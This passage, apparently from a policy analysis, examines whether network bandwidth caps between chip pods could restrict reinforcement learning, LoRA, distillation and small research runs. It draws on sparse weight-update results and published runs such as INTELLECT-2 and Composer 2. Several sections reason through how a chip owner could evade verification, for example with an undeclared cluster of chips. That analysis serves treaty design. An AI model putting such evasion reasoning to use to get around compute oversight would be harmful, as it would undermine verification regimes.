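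The attempts take up very little bandwidth. INTELLECT-2 collected 4,096 of them per round, each at most about 32,000 tokens long. At two bytes per token, that is less than 270 MB about every 21 minutes, or about 0.2 MB/s for the entire network of machines. The weights take up much more. A full copy of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model is 1,342 GB, as large as its gradient, and every pod that generates attempts needs the new version.

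### How much of a model changes between updates

In 2026 several teams found that developers don't need to send the full copy of the weights. The trainer keeps a precise four-byte version of each weight, and nearly all of these change at every step. But the chips that generate attempts usually work with a two-byte version that has only eight significant bits. RL changes the weights in very small steps, because bigger ones make training unstable, and rounding to two bytes usually erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. The small changes add up in the precise copy until they are large enough to change the two-byte version.

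*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the two-byte values stayed the same from one step to the next in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Hu and colleagues found that 99.3% to 99.4% stayed the same in a 30-billion-weight model under five versions of RL, and at least 98% in models of up to 671 billion weights. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 0.6% to 1.2% of the values changed per step early in training for six models, and about 2% somewhat later for two Qwen models.

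The trainer can therefore send a list of only the changed values and their positions, which gives the receiving chips exactly the same weights as a full copy would. For the 671-billion-weight model, Hu and colleagues put the list at about 31 GB. The table shows how long one pod would take to receive each kind of update under two of the proposed caps.

| Update | Size | At 100 KB/s | At 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
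| Full copy of the weights | 1,342 GB | 155 days | 37 hours |
| Changed values only | 31 GB | 3.6 days | 52 minutes |

Whether these times matter depends on how long an RL step takes. Jiang and colleagues cite a step for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, in which generating attempts took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of the total, so the whole step took nearly four hours. An update for a model of that size would be about 46 GB and take 77 minutes to send at 10 MB/s. The chips can keep generating attempts while it arrives, so the cap would hardly slow the run.

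At 100 KB/s the same update would take more than five days, and the attempts would come from a badly outdated model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommendation that the generating chips stay within eight steps of the trainer. They found that fewer than 2% of the values in their small models changed over eight steps. If that held for a trillion weights, an update every eight steps would be about 120 GB and would take two weeks to arrive at 100 KB/s. The work between updates takes 31 hours, so the run would take about 11 times as long. In the earlier example, the same cap slowed pretraining of a model this size by a factor of about 910. The lowest proposed cap would therefore hinder RL to some extent, but a cap a hundred times higher would not.

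### Published RL over slow links

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, did the first RL run of this kind at a useful scale. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of runs on a model with 32 billion weights. One central cluster updated the weights while volunteers' machines generated the attempts. Sending the full 62 GB of weights to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, which is about 74 MB/s. The volunteers' machines used weights up to two steps old, so the trainer's chips were seldom idle. The hundredfold compression that later teams reported would have cut the bandwidth needed to less than 1 MB/s.

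INTELLECT-2 improved only modestly on QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It scored 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and did slightly better at coding but slightly worse at following instructions. QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of RL, which left less room for improvement. Kryś and colleagues mention a later comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though it is unclear whether the slow links contributed.

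Its successor, INTELLECT-3, has 106 billion weights, and the research firm Sacra reports that Prime Intellect trained it with RL on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Two Vera Rubin racks can do more arithmetic than those chips. An owner whose pods each contained 1,000 chips could do a similar run without sending any data over the capped links.

Miahi and Belilovsky tested sparse updates over the public internet on models with 7 billion weights. Each update averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and the models improved steadily at mathematics and programming. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a similar system designed to cope with network faults between distant sites.

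The most significant case is commercial. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a programming tool, used RL on a model with 1.04 trillion weights. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts and received changes to the weights through ordinary cloud storage. On public programming tests, the finished model scored about as well as the best systems at the time. Cursor has not fully explained how it encodes the changes, so it is hard to tell how low a bandwidth cap the run could have worked under. But Cursor had no cap to get around, and spread the work across continents because it was a convenient way to use its chips.

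The weight updates still need fast links when the trainer is too big for one pod. If they take 18% of the computing, as in INTELLECT-2, a run on 10,000 chips needs a trainer of about 1,800 chips, or 25 racks. Miahi and Belilovsky split this job among four groups of chips, which worked separately for up to eight steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo. The models learned about as well as with ordinary training, and for the 7-billion-weight model each group sent 1.77 GB per exchange instead of 30.5 GB. Longer gaps made training less stable. These are the first published results for DiLoCo-style RL on language models, and they cover only small models solving math problems.

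### Low-rank updates and distillation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a d × d weight matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices of d × r values each and adds their product to the original, so the gradient has 2dr values instead of d². In Llama 3.1 405B, d is 16,384, so with r = 16 the gradient is 512 times smaller. The same reduction would shrink the gradient of a trillion-weight model from 2 TB to about 4 GB.

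Ordinary data-parallel training with LoRA would still be slow under a 10 MB/s cap. Each exchange would take about six and a half minutes, so a run with ten-second steps would take 40 times as long. With an exchange every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, it would take a little over twice as long. It is less certain what LoRA can teach a model, since it can only make a restricted kind of change. LoRA is a well-established way to adapt a finished model, but there is little evidence that it could replace pretraining.

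In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. Producing that output is inference, and it gives the same meter readings as serving users. At the top inference speed used earlier, 10,000 tokens per second per chip, a hall of 140 racks would generate a trillion tokens in under three hours, or in little more than a day at a tenth of that speed. Replay wouldn't raise an alarm either, because an approved model did write the text. A verifier could object only to the later training of the second model, which may fit in a single rack.

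MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a sharp fall in the cost of producing high-quality reasoning examples for training. The cost of running one standard set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year. MIRI thinks this creates the conditions for models to help train their successors, though the public data don't directly show whether companies are doing so.

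Rules based on counting have a related problem. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* predicts that a shift towards inference will reduce the need for huge single data centres and make thresholds on training compute less useful. But these methods still need many chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need. A complete register of chips would therefore still limit how much RL and distillation an owner could do, while a cap on link bandwidth might not.

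### A small undeclared cluster

Clymer argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that an owner could continue RL at close to normal efficiency under a bandwidth cap. If 5% of the owner's chips were undeclared, they could calculate the weight updates while the declared 95% generated attempts, which is inference and needs little bandwidth. The owner would have to get new weights into the declared pods and useful attempts out of them, and Clymer thinks current verification prototypes leave enough slack for both.

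The published runs suggest that this would slow training more than the argument implies. If generating attempts takes 4.5 times as much computing as the updates, a trainer with 5% of the chips can keep up with generators that use only 22.5%. The owner would use about a quarter of its chips, and the run would take nearly four times as long. Clymer answers that most attempts teach a model little, so the trainer could use only the most informative 5%, or even 1%. But in the RL results Clymer cites, performance starts to fall at a sixteenth of the data, or about 6%, which is far more than 1%.

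Slow links also delay updates. Clymer accepts that updates might arrive about 100 times less often than usual and expects RL to tolerate this, since attempts are getting longer and rounds slower. The eight-step recommendation suggests that RL can tolerate only so much delay. But the 2026 measurements strengthen the argument against the looser caps, because a list of changed values enters a pod much faster than a full copy. If a cap of 10 MB/s were the only check, the shortage of undeclared chips would probably hinder such a run more than the links would.

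Of the three added checks that Clymer proposes, proof that declared work fills the machines looks the most useful here, because generating attempts takes machine time even when it causes little traffic. Accurate replay would reveal that the output came from a changing model instead of the declared one. Memory wipes would restore the approved weights, so the owner would have to send in every change made since the start of the run.

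There is also a limit to what RL can do without better pretraining. Cursor chose the pretrained model Kimi K2.5 after testing several aspects of its knowledge of code, then pretrained it further on a large body of mostly programming data. To test whether this further pretraining helped, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining and followed each with the same RL run. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also scored higher in RL. A cap that prevents pretraining should therefore eventually hold back RL.

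This would help little in the first years of an agreement, when companies would already have today's best models to start from. INTELLECT-2's small gains suggest that further RL on a heavily trained model brings diminishing gains, but that was one run on a model with 32 billion weights, and the training often became unstable. The public evidence doesn't settle how far a large company could improve a frontier model by RL alone, which is a crucial question for interconnect limits.

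Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the difference in traffic applies mainly to pretraining that updates all the weights, and that a limit may not be effective against RL or LoRA, which their prototype left out. They propose studying whether RL can evade a limit and still add significant capabilities, and whether developers could pretrain a model with LoRA. Until someone answers these questions, the prototype supports only the claim that a limit obstructs ordinary pretraining.

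### Research through many small runs

Clymer also argues that AI research might continue even if no large run were possible. Each rack could train its own small model, and researchers would need to send only the results over the capped links. In Clymer's example, each rack of 100 chips trains a model about the size of GPT-3 every few hours.

That schedule is far too fast for a model trained with as much computation as GPT-3, whose 3.14 × 10²³ operations would keep 100 H100s busy for 36 days at their peak 16-bit speed. The schedule is plausible for a model that only matches GPT-3's ability. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year, as in the estimate cited in MIRI's treaty proposal, they have fallen about 700-fold in the six years since GPT-3. The same 100 H100s would then need a little over an hour at peak speed, or a few hours in practice.

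Small runs can't answer every research question, though, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Epoch AI says experiments take up most of the compute at AI companies partly because researchers need to test whether algorithms scale. A Vera Rubin rack running alone for a month could do about 1% to 3% of a 10²⁶-operation training run, depending on the number format. That is enough to reject many bad ideas and improve small models, but runs of that size give much weaker evidence about how a method would behave in a model trained with 100 times more compute. Researchers under a cap would therefore probably make progress more slowly and with more mistakes.

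A bandwidth cap between pods would not stop these experiments, because each one runs inside a single pod. The verifier would have to check that declared inference fully occupies the machines, or confine experiments to a supervised group of chips. Neither measure would cover undeclared chips. If an owner with as many chips as Google hid 5% of them, it could run 1,500 experiments at once, each on 100 chips, without fast links between the groups.
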